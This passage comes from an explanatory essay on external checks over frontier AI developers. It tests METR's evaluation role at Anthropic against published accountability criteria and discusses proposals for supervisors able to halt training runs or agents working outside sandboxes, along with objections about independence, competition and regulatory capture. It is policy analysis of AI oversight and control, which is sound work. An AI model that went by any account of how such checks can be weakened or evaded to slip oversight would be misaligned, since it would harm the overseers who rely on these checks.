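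3. What will the company do if AI develops new models too quickly for people to examine them?

An answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a stop that the company has used or tested under independent observation. The last requirement is included because a power that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact". A company that has not used or tested its stop must admit it.

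For the third question, they propose publishing how long each new generation of models took to build and how long independent reviewers took to complete a review they had defined in advance. If reviewing keeps taking longer than building, unresolved problems from one model may carry over into the next. Companies should therefore also publish a rule for what reviewers must finish before the next step. The two times don't measure safety, since the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

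#### The test applied to METR's work at Anthropic

METR's team inside Anthropic is an answer to the second question because it provides an outside check on the company's decisions.

- **Person.** Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to release. The public knows whom to ask about a yes, but nobody at METR has the authority to say no.
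- **Date.** Anthropic announced the arrangement on 15 October 2026, which meets the requirement.
- **Number.** The team has six members, but that does not measure its influence. A better number would be how many decisions Anthropic changed after METR objected, and no such count seems to be public.
- **Stop.** METR cannot halt a training run or a release, so there is no stop to use or test.

The arrangement meets one requirement fully and another in part. Anthropic could meet the others without giving METR any new power, by publishing the number of decisions changed and admitting that no outsider has stopped anything. A company can therefore pass the test even if no outsider can stop it. Passing is useful evidence that the company has been open about who holds control, but that openness does not restrain anyone.

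Rosenbacke and colleagues see publication as the first of three steps, followed by a contract and then a law. The contract would let an outside supervisor stop actions on a short, published list, such as starting a training run above a set size or letting agents work outside a sandbox. All the companies would pay the supervisor through a common fund. A concern would go first to a named manager, then to the board, and then to an independent body, with a deadline at each stage.

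Even this supervisor would have to learn about a problem in time. OpenAI's staff had the authority to stop the tests on 27 June, but they did not understand what they were seeing. The power to stop a test helps only with the decision to stop, and does not make it easier to notice or understand the problem beforehand.

### Objections to outside checks

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR also discloses that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. He is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority. His complaint about independence is weaker, since METR has criticised Anthropic's evidence and the wording of its public claims. However, METR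 now assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a blind spot at METR could affect the checks on both companies.

Redactions limit what anyone else can verify. METR could reveal that Anthropic had removed evidence, but readers still had to take its main findings largely on trust. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose showing a supervisor the full record and the public a summary, with a stated reason and time limit for anything withheld. Someone with power could then see the evidence without rivals getting it, but the public would have to trust the supervisor instead of the company.

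Rivals could gain ground if only some developers accept a check. Publishing who can stop a project would give rivals little advantage, but a waiting period would give them more. According to Parekh, Amodei says the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 60-day wait shortens that lead by about four months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* replies that slowing American developers would slow China too, presumably because Chinese companies learn from American models. If so, the lead would shrink by less than four months, though nobody knows how much less.

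A regulator that can block training would have great power over a valuable industry, and could favour some companies or yield to politicians. Amodei would limit this with a "well-defined administrative process". Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgements, but would still rather have the government make them than let companies judge their own products. Regulators may also fail to use the powers they have. Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years without using its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed in 2023. Limiting a regulator to a short list of actions it may stop would reduce the danger of abuse, but wouldn't make it more willing to use its powers.

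Other critics distrust any check that the industry designs for itself. Gyges argues that presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined an earlier OpenAI proposal for federal rules and found that its most detailed part was pre-emption, which would stop states from making their own rules. The proposal was much vaguer about thresholds, measurement methods and the bodies that would assess companies. A company that wanted fewer rules would write a proposal like that, but so might one that found pre-emption easier to draft.

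Checks designed by an industry can still lead to stronger ones. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their own clearing house examine them, and it could suspend or expel any that failed the examination. Legislators later wrote bank supervision into law. The clearing house could punish its members from the start, a power that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given its evaluators.
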